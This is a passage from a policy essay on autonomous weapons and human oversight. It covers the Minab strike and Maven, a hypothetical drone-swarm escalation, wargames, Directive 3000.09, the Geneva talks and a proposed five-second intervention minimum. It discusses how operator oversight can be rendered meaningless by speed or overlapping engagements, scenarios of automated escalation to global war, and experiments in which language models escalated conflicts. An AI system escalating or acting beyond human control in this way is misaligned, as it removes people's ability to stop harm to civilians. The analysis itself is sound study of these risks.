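2. By about 2017, builders had walled off the school. Commercial satellite images from 2018 show brightly painted walls and a football pitch.
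3. In 2019, an American analyst noted changes at the site, but in a system with no connection to the main database for targeting.
4. Before the war, staff fed the site into Maven under its old classification, and it emerged as a recommended target for the first day.
5. With Maven, they condensed much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to several minutes.
6. Nobody from the teams that assess the risk to civilians reviewed the site. The Pentagon had cut these teams by about 90%, and Central Command's had shrunk from ten people to one.

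A review might not have caught the error, and the published details of the imagery are not quite consistent. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* relays a report that targeting officials used images about seven years old, in which the school did not appear. Images of that age would date from around 2019, when the school's painted walls were already visible from space. Either the images were older than reported or nobody looked at them carefully.

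People had classified the school as a military base, and other people failed to correct the record, so none of this shows that software confused the two. The officials do blame excessive reliance on AI, because some staff at Central Command expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir, which makes Maven, told reporters that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence of a fault in its software.

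Both accounts can be true. If staff took the absence of a warning to mean that the target was sound, they made the error of omission that the experiments on automation bias did not test, even though the software may have worked as intended. Palantir has since added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target for reasons to disqualify it. According to the Los Angeles Times article, one person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the function had already caught some anomalies. That is a small piece of evidence in favour of machines, since software can repeat a tedious check on thousands of targets without the lapses in attention that boredom causes in people.

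People chose and approved the target at Minab, so the strike is not a test of autonomous weapons. David Deptula, a retired general who planned the air campaign in the 1991 Gulf War, told Task & Purpose that the critical distinction is between AI that supports the process of finding and striking targets and AI that controls it. Minab fell on the acceptable side of that distinction because people were involved at every stage. The planning was quick and the missiles hit the location they were sent to, but the description of the target was wrong.

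American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war. If the school had been the only mistake among them, the error rate would have been below 0.1%. That would look excellent in test results, but a missile that hits an empty shed counts the same in an error rate as one that hits a full classroom.

Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* describes another strike that harmed civilians on the same day as the Minab strike, in Lamerd, where an American weapon scattered tungsten pellets over a sports complex and a residential area and killed 22 people. The newspaper does not attribute any part of the Lamerd strike to software.

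### The comparison with people under fire

Defenders of autonomous weapons reasonably reply to these objections that a machine only has to make better decisions than the person it would replace, who may be exhausted and under fire. It would be misleading to compare a drone's worst performance with the judgment of a well-rested analyst who has plenty of time.

People also make terrible mistakes without autonomous weapons. In August 2021, an American drone strike in Kabul killed 10 civilians because the people who had followed a car for about eight hours misidentified its driver as a terrorist. The Air Force's inspector general blamed confirmation bias and breakdowns in communication. The finding of confirmation bias supports Arkin's point that people bend evidence to fit what they expect.

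The Kabul operators were not under fire, however, and neither are most people who supervise drones. Arkin's robot can wait before firing because nobody dies if it is destroyed. The same is true of a remotely piloted drone, whose operator can let it be shot down instead of firing first. Remote control provides much of the benefit Arkin hopes for, whether or not the software chooses the targets. Autonomy would add most where the operator is tired or overloaded, or can't reach the drone at all.

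An army can also combine people and software by letting software search the video and having a person check what it finds. This takes advantage of the different mistakes the two make. The person needs time to check, and there is usually enough when a drone is circling over a parked truck, but often not when a ship is under missile attack.

Armies could replace much of this argument with measurements by testing crews, software and the two together on the same recordings, with known answers, from places and weather that were new to all of them. Some of the crews should be tired and short of time. The testers would have to count missed targets as well as wrong attacks, because a designer can usually reduce one by accepting more of the other. Software that attacks only when it is 99% confident will hit fewer ambulances than software that attacks at 80%, but it will also let more tanks escape.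 The patience that Arkin describes in robots therefore depends partly on this threshold, which a commander will be tempted to lower when enemy tanks are escaping or winning. Even a high threshold won't protect people if the software's confidence is as misplaced as it was in the Air Force's missile test.

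## Does acting at machine speed make escalation more likely?

When both sides have autonomous groups, one side's mistake can trigger the other side's software within seconds. A supervisor then has to stop an exchange of fire instead of a single attack, but controls only one side's weapons. The result could be escalation, the growth of a conflict in intensity or area. Nobody seems to have published a record of two such groups fighting each other, so the evidence comes from reasoning, wargames and incidents with remotely piloted aircraft.

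### How two groups could start a fight

In a hypothetical example, two hostile states, Blue and Red, each patrol their side of a disputed border with 20 armed drones. Neither command wants a fight, and each has given its drones rules that it considers defensive.

1. A gust of wind pushes a Blue drone across the border.
2. Red's rules are to intercept intruders, so two Red drones fly towards it.
3. Blue's rules treat armed drones that approach at speed as attackers. The Blue drone fires and misses.
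4. Red's rules allow the whole group to return fire, and it does.
5. Blue's rules allow the same.

Each side could have tested its own software for years without discovering this sequence, because it depends on the enemy's rules, which are secret.

Suppose every surviving drone has a 20% chance of destroying an enemy drone in each five-second period, and no two drones shoot at the same target. Each group then loses an average of a fifth of its remaining drones every five seconds.

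| Time since both groups opened fire | What people could have done by then | Drones left on each side |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | – | 20 |
| 5 s | The operators have noticed and are trying to understand | 16 |
| 10 s | An order to cease fire could have taken effect (8.5 s in the earlier example) | 13 |
| 30 s | An operator has told headquarters | 5 |
| 1 min | Headquarters is looking for someone with authority to call the enemy | 1 |
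| 2 min | The two commands are in contact | 0 |

If both operators order a ceasefire as fast as they can, each side still loses six or seven drones. If only Blue stops after 10 seconds, and its 13 remaining drones hold their fire and stay where they are, Red's 13 destroy them all in about 25 seconds. If Blue's drones keep shooting, about four survive that long. Retreating might be better unless Red's rules include pursuit, but Blue's operator doesn't know whether they do.

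If nobody intervenes, this fight ends within two minutes because both sides run out of drones. It spreads only if the software can call in other units, such as missile batteries, or if people respond to the loss with a larger attack. Some of the more alarming scenarios assume the software can call in other units. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes leaders who encode stricter defence policies into their border drones to show toughness during negotiations. One violation then triggers an automated response that crosses another boundary, and so on until a global war kills almost everyone. For that to happen, governments would have to automate every level of the response, not just the border patrols.

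*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) argues that governments are already willing to automate retaliation. Its example is MonsterMind, a US National Security Agency programme revealed by a leak in 2014. As the paper describes it, however, MonsterMind would have detected and blocked cyberattacks, which is very different from retaliating with force.

### Accidents and decisions to strike first

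The border fight is accidental escalation, because nobody decided to start it. A war can also begin deliberately, when a leader attacks first because waiting seems too dangerous. In GovAI's *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills*, Horowitz says autonomous weapons could affect stability through their greater speed and through reduced human control over battlefield choices. Reduced control matters most for accidents, while speed can also give leaders a reason to strike first.

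The border example shows how strong that reason can be. If Red opens fire five seconds before Blue, Blue has 16 drones left when it returns fire. With the 20% chance unchanged, Red destroys all of Blue's drones and keeps about 11 of its own, whereas without the head start the two sides would have destroyed each other. Either commander therefore has a strong incentive to fire first if they suspect the other side is about to fire.

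Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, applies this logic to nuclear weapons. Leaders who fear losing a fast conventional war before they have time to think may prepare to launch nuclear weapons on warning of an attack, or authorise subordinates in advance to make the decision. He notes that leaders' beliefs about speed affect their behaviour more than the actual speed does. Speed also pushes people towards quick, intuitive judgements. But he says there isn't enough evidence for even a weak empirical claim about how AI will affect nuclear stability.

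A better stop order could prevent some accidents, but it does nothing about a leader who has thought about the danger and decided to attack.

### The comparison with the flash crash

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged within minutes and recovered most of the loss almost as quickly. A joint inquiry by the US Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission traced much of the fall to one large investor's selling program. The program was selling 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, at a rate that depended on trading volume but not on price. High-speed trading programs bought some of these contracts and passed them back and forth, trading more than 27,000 in 14 seconds while adding only about 200 to their combined holdings. This raised the volume, which made the investor's program sell faster.

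The exchange's computer then automatically halted trading in the contract for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and began to recover.

Paul Scharre has popularised the term "flash war" for a military version of a stock market flash crash. In both cases, programs that nobody has tested together follow rules their owners consider sensible, and each program's output becomes input for the others. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) makes the same comparison, and adds that a market crash costs only money.

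In some ways, a war would be worse, because no one could halt both sides at once or undo a missile strike. The traders had all agreed to use an exchange that could stop every one of them, and the exchanges cancelled thousands of trades made at absurd prices.

The halt worked even though five seconds was far too short for anyone to understand what was happening. It broke the feedback between the programs and gave buyers time to return. A short pause in the border fight would also break the feedback, but only if both groups paused at the same time.

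In other ways, machine speed is more dangerous in markets. A trading program can place thousands of orders a second, while drones have to fly to their targets and soon run out of ammunition. The trading programs were also connected through the same markets, but a border patrol of drones has no automatic connection to the rest of an army unless somebody builds one. A drone fight could therefore be as sudden as the flash crash without spreading as far.

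### What happened in wargames

Wargames, in which people make decisions in a simulated conflict, provide some evidence about what commanders would do with such weapons. The speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation in a wargame run for *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, a report from the research organisation RAND (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, 2020). This shows that players can lose control in this way, but a single game can't show how often it would happen.

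RAND also found that players switched their systems to different levels of autonomy to signal resolve. This is like throwing the steering wheel out of the window in a game of chicken, which forces the other driver to swerve but works only if that driver sees it happen. An opponent can't see a software setting, so they may not notice or believe the signal, and the side that sent it has still given up some control. Wong and colleagues also expect machines to be worse than people at understanding signals, especially attempts to de-escalate.

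In *Human vs. Machine: Behavioral Differences between Expert Humans and Language Models in Wargame Simulations* (2024), Lamparth, Corso and colleagues tested how people respond after an autonomous weapon makes a mistake. They divided 214 national-security experts into 48 teams that advised the US president during a simulated crisis near Taiwan. An American carrier group faced many small vessels of China's maritime militia, and each team recommended rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. The researchers randomly varied how accurate the weapon was and how well its crew had trained. In the second stage, the president used the weapon regardless of the team's advice, and it misfired, causing Chinese casualties. The researchers also randomly varied whether China then tried to escalate or to preserve the status quo.

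The weapon's accuracy and the crew's training had no measurable effect on the teams' recommendations. This is slightly worrying because a less accurate weapon should have stricter rules, but 48 teams are too few to rule out a modest effect. China's behaviour did affect how the teams responded to the accident, so an accident may be containable if each side can see that the other wants to contain it. The experts had time to look for signs of this, but a group of weapons programmed to return fire would do so without checking.

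Lamparth and colleagues also had three language models simulate the teams. The models were more likely than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but two were also more likely to use the AI weapon to select targets. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) describes a similar experiment by Rivera and colleagues (2024), in which language models ran eight countries and all five models tested escalated in some form. These experiments test the advice software might give leaders, not how groups of weapons behave, and the models are now at least two years old.

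CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* reports that the level of a rival's AI had no observable effect on experienced players' strategy in randomised crisis games held in early 2023. This is evidence against the idea that leaders will panic simply because an enemy has better software, though players in a game do not risk losing real forces.

### Losing a drone instead of a crew

Replacing crewed aircraft with drones could make escalation less likely, because people care less about losing a machine. *Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022) tested this with 28 people with military experience, randomly divided into seven teams. Each team acted as a US planning cell and had 30 minutes to respond after a fictional country shot down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft. Four teams heard that the aircraft was a Predator drone. The other three heard that it was a crewed MC-12 and that all four people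 on board had died.

| | Drone lost (4 teams) | Crewed aircraft lost (3 teams) |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended military strikes | 0 | 3 |
| Planned to recover the wreckage or remains by force | 1, and only "if easy" | 2 |
| Relied on diplomacy, threats or shows of force | 4 | 0 |

If three of the seven teams were going to recommend strikes regardless of the type of aircraft, the chance that those three would be the teams that had lost a crew is 1 in 35. The teams' discussions also suggest that the type of aircraft mattered. A colonel on one of the teams that had lost a crew said, "The gloves are off." Members of the drone teams joked about the loss, and one of those teams agreed that "We are not going to war over a Predator."

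A survey of 158 US military officers produced a similar result. The officers recommended stronger retaliation for the loss of a crewed aircraft than for the loss of an uncrewed one, even when the pilot was rescued, so deaths were not the only reason for the difference.

Real governments have behaved in much the same way. Turkey destroyed a Russian drone in October 2015, and Russia publicly ignored it. When Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet a month later, Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels in Syria. After Iran shot down a US Navy drone worth $130 million in 2019, the United States responded with a cyberattack instead of an airstrike. President Trump said it would have made "a big, big difference" if someone had been on board.

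This is the best experimental evidence on the subject, and it favours unmanned systems. But the people who showed restraint had half an hour to think, and some of them considered stronger action until their teammates talked them out of it. Software that returns fire within a second leaves no time for this discussion in the first exchange, even if it still takes place before the next one.

The experiment also involved only one cheap aircraft. Lin-Greenberg expects repeated losses to provoke stronger responses, particularly from states with few drones. Even in his games, one team threatened to use force if Katunia attacked again. If a group of autonomous weapons accidentally killed a ship's crew, it would cause the kind of loss that led all three teams to recommend strikes.

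Having less to lose can also tempt leaders into more confrontations. In another wargame, Lin-Greenberg found that people may be more willing to shoot down a rival's drone because they expect little retaliation. He now argues that drones produce more frequent but generally less intense conflicts, according to Boston University's *The Remote Revolution*. Whether this makes war more likely overall depends on how much the number of confrontations rises and how much the risk from each one falls. If drones tripled the number of confrontations but cut the chance of each one leading to war by three-quarters, the overall risk would fall by 25%. If they only halved that chance, the overall risk would rise by 50%.

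### When speed gives people more time

Horowitz points out that faster algorithms can give leaders more time to decide how to respond to a missile launch, because they recognise the launch sooner. Suppose a missile takes 20 minutes to arrive, and software cuts the time needed to identify it from 5 minutes to 1. The leaders then have 19 minutes to decide instead of 15. They lose the extra time if they let the software respond as well.

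In 1983, a Soviet early-warning system wrongly reported an American nuclear attack. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors it was a malfunction. A faster warning would have given him more time to question it. If the response had been automatic, his doubts could not have affected it.

Horowitz also argues that many warnings about AI and nuclear war assume that armed forces will behave foolishly. He says commanders want weapons that work, test them extensively and dislike giving up control, and leaders usually avoid limiting their own options. He may be right about nuclear weapons, but with conventional weapons, the players in RAND's wargame did limit their own options because they thought it would impress the enemy.

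Faster defence can also remove the incentive to strike first. In the border example, Red gained its advantage because Blue took five seconds to respond. If Blue's group could return fire immediately, Red would gain much less from surprise. On a larger scale, a country that expects to survive a first strike can wait before attacking. Horowitz predicts that nuclear states will take fewer risks with AI if they are confident they could still retaliate after an attack.

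Immediate return fire discourages deliberate attacks, but it also makes accidental ones harder to contain, which is how one stray drone led to a battle. In a crisis, a commander may have good reason to fear both a planned attack and an accident. One who is more worried about a planned attack will want immediate return fire switched on, while one who is more worried about accidents will want a person to approve the first shot.

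### Measures that could slow an exchange

Governments could agree on measures to prevent such clashes or stop them from spreading. Some of these measures give people more time to decide, while others only help them use the time they have.

| Measure | Effect in the border example | Could the enemy check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Hotline between the commands | None on the first two minutes; helps before the next attack | Yes, by calling |
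| 50 km between the groups | Just over 10 minutes before they meet | Yes, by radar |
| Five-second pause before each round of fire, on both sides | Doubles the length of the fight | Hardly |
| Sharing information about how the systems behave | None once the fight has started; may prevent it | Partly |

A hotline is too slow to save the drones, but it could keep the fight from leading to a war. If Blue's command can explain within an hour that its drone drifted across the border, Red's leaders have some reason to treat the fight as an accident. They may doubt the explanation, though, because a deliberate attacker would also want to give it.

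Keeping opposing groups further apart gives people much more time to intervene. Two groups flying towards each other at 40 metres per second each would meet in 12.5 seconds if they started 1 kilometre apart, and in 625 seconds if they started 50 kilometres apart. A drone that strays 2 kilometres into a wide buffer zone also need not trigger a response. The benefit shrinks with faster weapons, since a missile at 900 metres per second crosses 50 kilometres in 56 seconds. Buffer zones are hardest to agree on where they would help most, because rivals who dispute a stretch of sea both want their drones in it.

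Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon* describes a tabletop game, run by the think tank CNAS and the Hoover Institution, in which China and the United States both deployed large uncrewed forces in the South China Sea. Some existing rules for avoiding collisions require lookouts, which an unmanned vessel can't carry, and others cover only vehicles with crews. The players concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt new safety rules even if China refused to do the same or broke its promises. Tom Shugart, the retired submarine commander who convened the game, argues that the US would give up little by doing so, because it would probably program its vehicles to behave that way anyway. Predictable behaviour by one side removes one source of surprise, but it also lets an opponent judge how far he can push. Russian pilots have already harassed American drones over Syria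 and forced one into the Black Sea.

Horowitz suggests an Autonomous Incidents Agreement, modelled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union. It would create a forum for states to share information about their deployment of military systems that use machine learning. If Blue had known that Red's drones approach intruders to escort them, it might have written a less sensitive rule. But states will be reluctant to describe their rules in enough detail to prevent such a clash, since an enemy could use the same details to trick or evade the group.

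A compulsory pause is the measure closest to a trading halt. ARI's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show* justifies its proposed five-second minimum partly with research on driving, like that of Lu and colleagues. Five seconds might let an operator catch an obvious mistake, but it is too short for two governments that need minutes to reach each other. If both sides paused for five seconds before each round of fire, one or two drones on each side would still be flying after two minutes, instead of none.

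If only Blue paused, Red would get the five-second head start that let it destroy Blue's whole group. ARI warns that too long a delay could give China or Russia the advantage. It would let commanders waive the minimum delay, but they would be most likely to do so in a crisis, when an accidental clash is also most dangerous. Since the pause exists only in software, neither side could be sure that the other had kept it.

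A limit on automatic fire is easier for one side to adopt alone. Blue could let its group fire ten shots in self-defence, then make it withdraw until a person authorises more. It could also prevent the software from calling in other units. Blue might lose more drones, but its commanders, rather than the software, would decide whether to start a larger fight over the loss of 20 machines.

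## What do the rules require, and who answers when there was no time to intervene?

Most of the specific rules on autonomous weapons are ones that countries set for their own weapons, as Blue's ten-shot limit would be. No treaty deals with these weapons by name. The general laws of war still apply, but the governments that wrote them assumed that people would choose the targets. Neither kind of rule sets a minimum time for an operator to stop an attack.

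### The American directive

The main US policy is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. It is the source of the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", but it doesn't define "appropriate". It determines which weapons need an extra review, in which three senior officials must approve the weapon before formal development and again before fielding. As Lawfare points out, the directive doesn't ban any type of weapon, though people often think it does.

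Whether a weapon needs this review depends mainly on who chooses the targets. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but "any tank of this model" does not. The software may still rank the chosen targets, time the shots and steer the weapon. If an operator picks three vehicles and lets the drones divide them up, the weapon is semi-autonomous and needs no senior review. If the operator instead draws a box on a map and orders an attack on any armoured vehicle inside it, the weapon is autonomous.

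Several requirements concern stopping a weapon. It must complete its engagements within a time and an area that match the commander's intentions, and if it can't, it must break off or ask the operator for further input. Paul Scharre, in his CNAS notes on the text, says that the limit on area was new in 2023. He also notes that the wording on testing and training became weaker. They once had to "ensure" that weapons would behave this way, and now have to "provide sufficient confidence" that they will. The operator's screen must give clear feedback on the weapon's status, and there must be clear procedures for switching its functions off.

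The directive's closest thing to a rule about time is its definition of an "operator-supervised" autonomous weapon, which requires that operators be able to intervene and end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". This test is sensible because it compares the operator's speed with the weapon's, but it gives no figure for the damage or the time. Before fielding, reviewers must verify that the interface and the training have been demonstrated, but a demonstration with one alert would be weak evidence of how an operator would handle ten.

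Supervised weapons are also exempt from senior review if they defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or mass attacks and select only equipment, not people, as targets. The previous edition of the Department of Defense's rules had a similar exception for manned installations and platforms. The 2023 edition adds weapons that protect deployed unmanned vehicles. In the border example, drones that return fire at other drones seem to qualify, so a group that could start an accidental battle might never get a senior review.

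The previous edition also required designers of semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned vehicles to make sure that a weapon that lost contact would not pick new targets for itself. The 2023 edition omits this requirement. A weapon that picked new targets after losing contact would still count as autonomous, so it would normally need a review, but reviewers could approve it.

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the reviews in cases of urgent military need. Human Rights Watch (2023) urged the Pentagon to limit these waivers and make the reviews transparent. Unless the reviews are transparent, outsiders cannot learn how much human judgment the reviewers consider appropriate.

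### Changes in 2026

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed a national security memorandum that ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline. Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement* (2026) warns that the update could radically change the American approach.

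The memorandum offers little guidance. AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026) reports that it calls for AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". A weapon could do that while leaving its operator no time to intervene. The Pentagon's definitions of autonomous weapons determine which weapons get a senior review. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argues for updating those definitions instead of replacing them.

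In April, the Pentagon revised its doctrine on how American forces choose targets, and Bloomberg later obtained the text. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that a new chapter on the future predicts a move from systems in which a human initiates actions (a human in the loop) to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" (a human on the loop). The chapter adds that the speed of war and enemies' progress in AI may require "completely autonomous systems". A Pentagon official replied that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions". The two statements don't strictly conflict, since the first is a forecast and the second describes the present. How much the official's statement rules out depends on which decisions count as critical.

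The Pentagon is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command for such weapons. An internal memo set near-term deadlines for this work exactly two months after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed the command, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

### What the laws of war require

The laws of war, or international humanitarian law, bind every armed force whatever weapons it uses. Their most detailed rules on attacks are in a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. The United States has not ratified this addition but accepts many of its rules as customary law. Attackers must distinguish military targets from civilians and must not cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage they expect. Those who plan an attack must do everything feasible to check that the target is a military one.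 They also have, in effect, a legal duty to intervene, because they must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent while it is under way that the target is not military.

None of this specifies how much control a person must have over an autonomous weapon. McFarland derives a minimum from people's legal duties in *Minimum levels of human intervention in autonomous attacks*, a summary of his research for the University of Queensland. He argues that because the law places duties on people, not machines, people must be able to intervene enough to meet the duties they would normally have in the operation. To do this, they need enough information about the attack and enough ability to change what the weapon does.

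In McFarland's account, the people responsible for an attack must keep the *practical* ability to meet their obligations. Suppose a group of drones shows its operator nothing until the moment of impact, and the target is an ambulance. The operator has not broken the duty to cancel, because it never became apparent to them that the target was an ambulance. The fault would lie with whoever chose a weapon that gave its operator so little information, so an army could not avoid the duty by buying worse displays.

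It is harder to say how much ability to intervene is enough. McFarland acknowledges that armies often use weapons that nobody can stop, such as missiles that no one can guide in flight and mines left unattended for long periods. He suggests treating intervention as a way to manage risk. The person in charge has to watch for developments that make an unlawful outcome too likely, and be able to respond. Autonomous weapons add their own risks, including complex software, failures in conditions that the designers did not prepare for, and a "runaway failure" that nobody can interrupt.

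The law may therefore require much more intervention in one attack than in another. Suppose a group attacks armoured vehicles on a road where a civilian vehicle appears every 30 seconds, and the software mistakes 2% of civilian vehicles for armoured ones. In a 30-second attack, the chance of a mistake is 2%. In 10 minutes, 20 civilian vehicles pass, and the chance of at least one mistake rises to 33%. A commander can reduce the risk by shortening the attack, choosing an emptier road, or making sure that somebody can stop a wrong attack in time. If the first two are impossible, the third becomes much more important. However, McFarland's approach sets no limit on acceptable risk, and commanders who want to use the weapon will tend to find the risk acceptable.

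### The talks in Geneva

Governments have discussed rules for autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as booby traps and blinding lasers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so a single state can block a proposal.

Their latest review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026. Members gave a group of government experts two years to develop an "instrument" on autonomous weapons (News, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty*, 2026). The experts will also recommend whether the instrument should be legally binding. Brazil, Austria and five other countries had proposed formal negotiations on a binding one. About 100 states wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this (Khaama Press, *UN Talks on Killer Robots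 End Without Binding Agreement*). Earlier that week, several formal meetings had been cancelled because Russia objected over procedure (The News International, *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'*, 2026).

The previous review conference, in December 2021, also sent the subject back to experts. Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter* reported then that the United States preferred a non-binding text and that Russia did not want to commit itself in advance. The new mandate goes further by giving the experts an instrument to draft and a deadline.

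The International Committee of the Red Cross cites a higher count, the 163 states that supported a resolution in a committee of the UN General Assembly in October. But the resolution called for negotiating "an instrument", and some governments probably voted for it because an instrument, unlike a treaty, need not be binding.

States differ on what the rules should require of the person who has to stop a weapon. The Red Cross wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable and those that target people directly, and to restrict the rest. A draft that experts discussed in 2025 called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", partly through limits on targets, duration and area. Like the American phrase, this wording lets whoever judges the context decide how many seconds a person must have to intervene.

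China has put more emphasis on the ability to stop a weapon. In a 2018 paper for the talks, it listed five basic characteristics of lethal autonomous weapons, including that nobody can terminate them once they have started. On a strict reading, a weapon with a stop button would fall outside this description even if its operator never had time to press it. A treaty that used this definition could therefore permit almost every weapon in this field.

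States that want stronger rules could negotiate without the objectors, as many did when they banned anti-personnel mines. They would probably get a stricter text sooner, but it would not bind the countries that are building many of these weapons.

### A five-second minimum

In April 2026, ARI proposed adding its five-second minimum to American law. The minimum would apply before any autonomous weapon uses lethal force, except for defensive systems that cannot tolerate a delay. Commanders who waived it for a mission would have to notify Congress. ARI also wants the rule to shift the burden of justification to commanders who remove the person from the decision.

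It is much less clear that the evidence supports *five* seconds. ARI cites Lu and colleagues' driving experiment, which it summarises as showing that people understand very little in under three seconds and gain little after about seven. But the viewers' grasp of the cars' positions and speeds kept improving well after seven seconds. The result is a reason to reject a one-second window, but not a reason to choose five seconds in particular.

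ARI's own argument about air defence implies a longer minimum. It claims that an operator with ten seconds or less cannot process a recommendation and override it, so there is no meaningful difference between automatic and manual modes. If that is true, a five-second window is also too short. ARI bases the claim partly on the shooting down of the British Tornado in 2003, when it says the operator had less than ten seconds. The British inquiry put the time at about a minute, so the case is poor evidence about windows of five or ten seconds.

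ARI describes five seconds as a minimum, not an ideal, and concedes that time alone does not guarantee real oversight. That minimum would have some value because it gives an attentive operator time to halt the whole group, though probably not to judge a single attack.

The rule must also specify what happens if the operator does not respond. ARI says its proposal would make semi-autonomous operation the default, which suggests that the weapon must wait for approval. But a weapon that announces a target, waits five seconds and fires unless someone objects would also provide a five-second window. If Congress wanted the weapon to wait for approval, it would have to write that requirement into the law.

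A bigger problem is that ARI doesn't specify how to count the seconds when one operator faces many engagements. Suppose several drones propose attacks at once, so that their windows run simultaneously. With the figures from the drone example, the operator needs 1.5 seconds to notice the proposals and 6 seconds to judge each one.

| Attacks proposed at once | Share of a five-second window for each | Time needed to judge them all |
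|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 s | 7.5 s |
| 2 | 2.5 s | 13.5 s |
| 5 | 1 s | 31.5 s |
| 20 | 0.25 s | 121.5 s |

A group of 20 drones could comply with the law while giving its operator a quarter of a second per target, if all 20 five-second windows for intervening ran at the same time. Congress could prevent this by forbidding one operator's windows to overlap. Each operator could then authorise at most 12 attacks a minute, and 20 attacks would take 100 seconds. Armies would resist this rule because it would prevent most simultaneous strikes under one operator.

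When the window starts also matters. If it starts when the drone picks a target, some of the five seconds may pass before the proposal reaches the operator's screen. With Swarmer's limit of one transmission to the drones per minute, a veto would usually arrive after the window had closed. For a veto to work, the window would have to start when the operator can see the target, and the drone would have to wait until it could receive an answer.

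The exemptions could remove much of the rule's effect, because "defensive" can be read broadly. Both groups in the border example were defending themselves by their own rules, and both sides would probably claim the exemption. The waiver has a similar weakness, because the commander who wants to attack decides whether to use it. Notifying Congress helps lawmakers see how often commanders use the waiver but can't stop the attack in question.

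The rules could require operators to show in tests that they can stop errors, instead of guaranteeing them a minimum time to intervene. The Pentagon would test ordinary operators with the real interface and the largest number of drones they would supervise, plant wrong targets without warning, and field the weapon only if the operators stopped a stated share of the errors. This would put a number on the directive's phrase about stopping an attack before unacceptable damage occurs. It would cost more than a minimum-time rule, and the testers might plant errors that are too easy to spot. But it would account for the difficulty of one operator supervising 20 drones, which a five-second minimum alone would not.

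### What Congress has done

ARI's paper does not attach its proposal to a bill. Congress has so far mostly asked for information. The defence act for 2024 requires the Pentagon to notify the defence committees within 30 days of any change to Directive 3000.09. The act for 2025 requires the Pentagon to report regularly until 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys. The committees should therefore learn fairly quickly what the 2026 update changes, even if the public does not.

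Attempts to restrict the use of force have focused on nuclear weapons. A bipartisan bill introduced in 2023 would have barred federal funding for an autonomous system that launches a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control. A later defence act made it US policy to keep positive human action in nuclear launch decisions. Neither measure would affect a group of small armed drones.

Defense One reported that lawmakers have also asked the Pentagon whether it used AI in the Minab strike. Such questions are hard to answer without records of what the software recommended and how people responded.

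### One wrongful strike

An example makes the limits of these rules easier to see. Suppose a commander approves an attack on three armoured vehicles near a road. One operator supervises six drones, which are allowed to attack for ten minutes inside a marked area. The commander has switched on a setting that lets the software find a replacement target if an approved vehicle disappears.

Four minutes later, one of the vehicles drives under cover. The software looks for another, mislabels an ambulance as an armoured vehicle and sends a drone towards it from 400 metres away. At 40 metres per second, the drone will arrive in 10 seconds. The operator is checking whether another vehicle is still working and notices the drone's turn only after 4 seconds. Understanding it takes 5 seconds and deciding takes 1, so the operator decides to veto the attack just as the drone hits the ambulance.

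| | What they knew | What they could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | A drone had turned, as drones had done nine times already in this attack | Halted the whole group with 4 seconds to spare, without knowing whether the turn was wrong |
| Commander | The replacement setting was on, and civilians used the road | Switched the setting off, or given the operator fewer drones |
| Developer | In tests, the software took 2% of ambulances for armoured vehicles | Disclosed this figure, or made every new target wait for approval |
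| State | Its reviewers had seen a demonstration with one drone | Required a test with six drones and a check against known medical vehicles |

Everyone listed in the table could have prevented the deaths, but each has a plausible excuse. The operator had no time to intervene, the commander used an approved weapon within its instructions, the developer met the contract, and the officials followed the review procedure.

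The developer could do nothing once the drones were in service. According to Mondaq, Trump's memorandum requires contract terms ensuring that no company can disable or materially change an AI system. An army has good reason to insist on this, because a supplier could otherwise switch off its weapons in the middle of a war. But it also means that the developer has to tell the user what it knows about the ambulances before the attack. Companies also have little power to set conditions. AP reports that when Anthropic wanted contractual assurances that its AI would not be used in fully autonomous weapons, Hegseth insisted on any use that the Pentagon considered lawful, and the dispute went to court.

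Criminal law would probably not cover any of the four. War crimes generally require intent or knowledge, and lawyers disagree about whether recklessness is enough. Commanders can also be guilty of failing to prevent crimes by their subordinates, but a drone is not a subordinate that can commit a crime. A military court could still punish somebody for neglecting a duty if it could establish what the duty was.

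### Three views of responsibility

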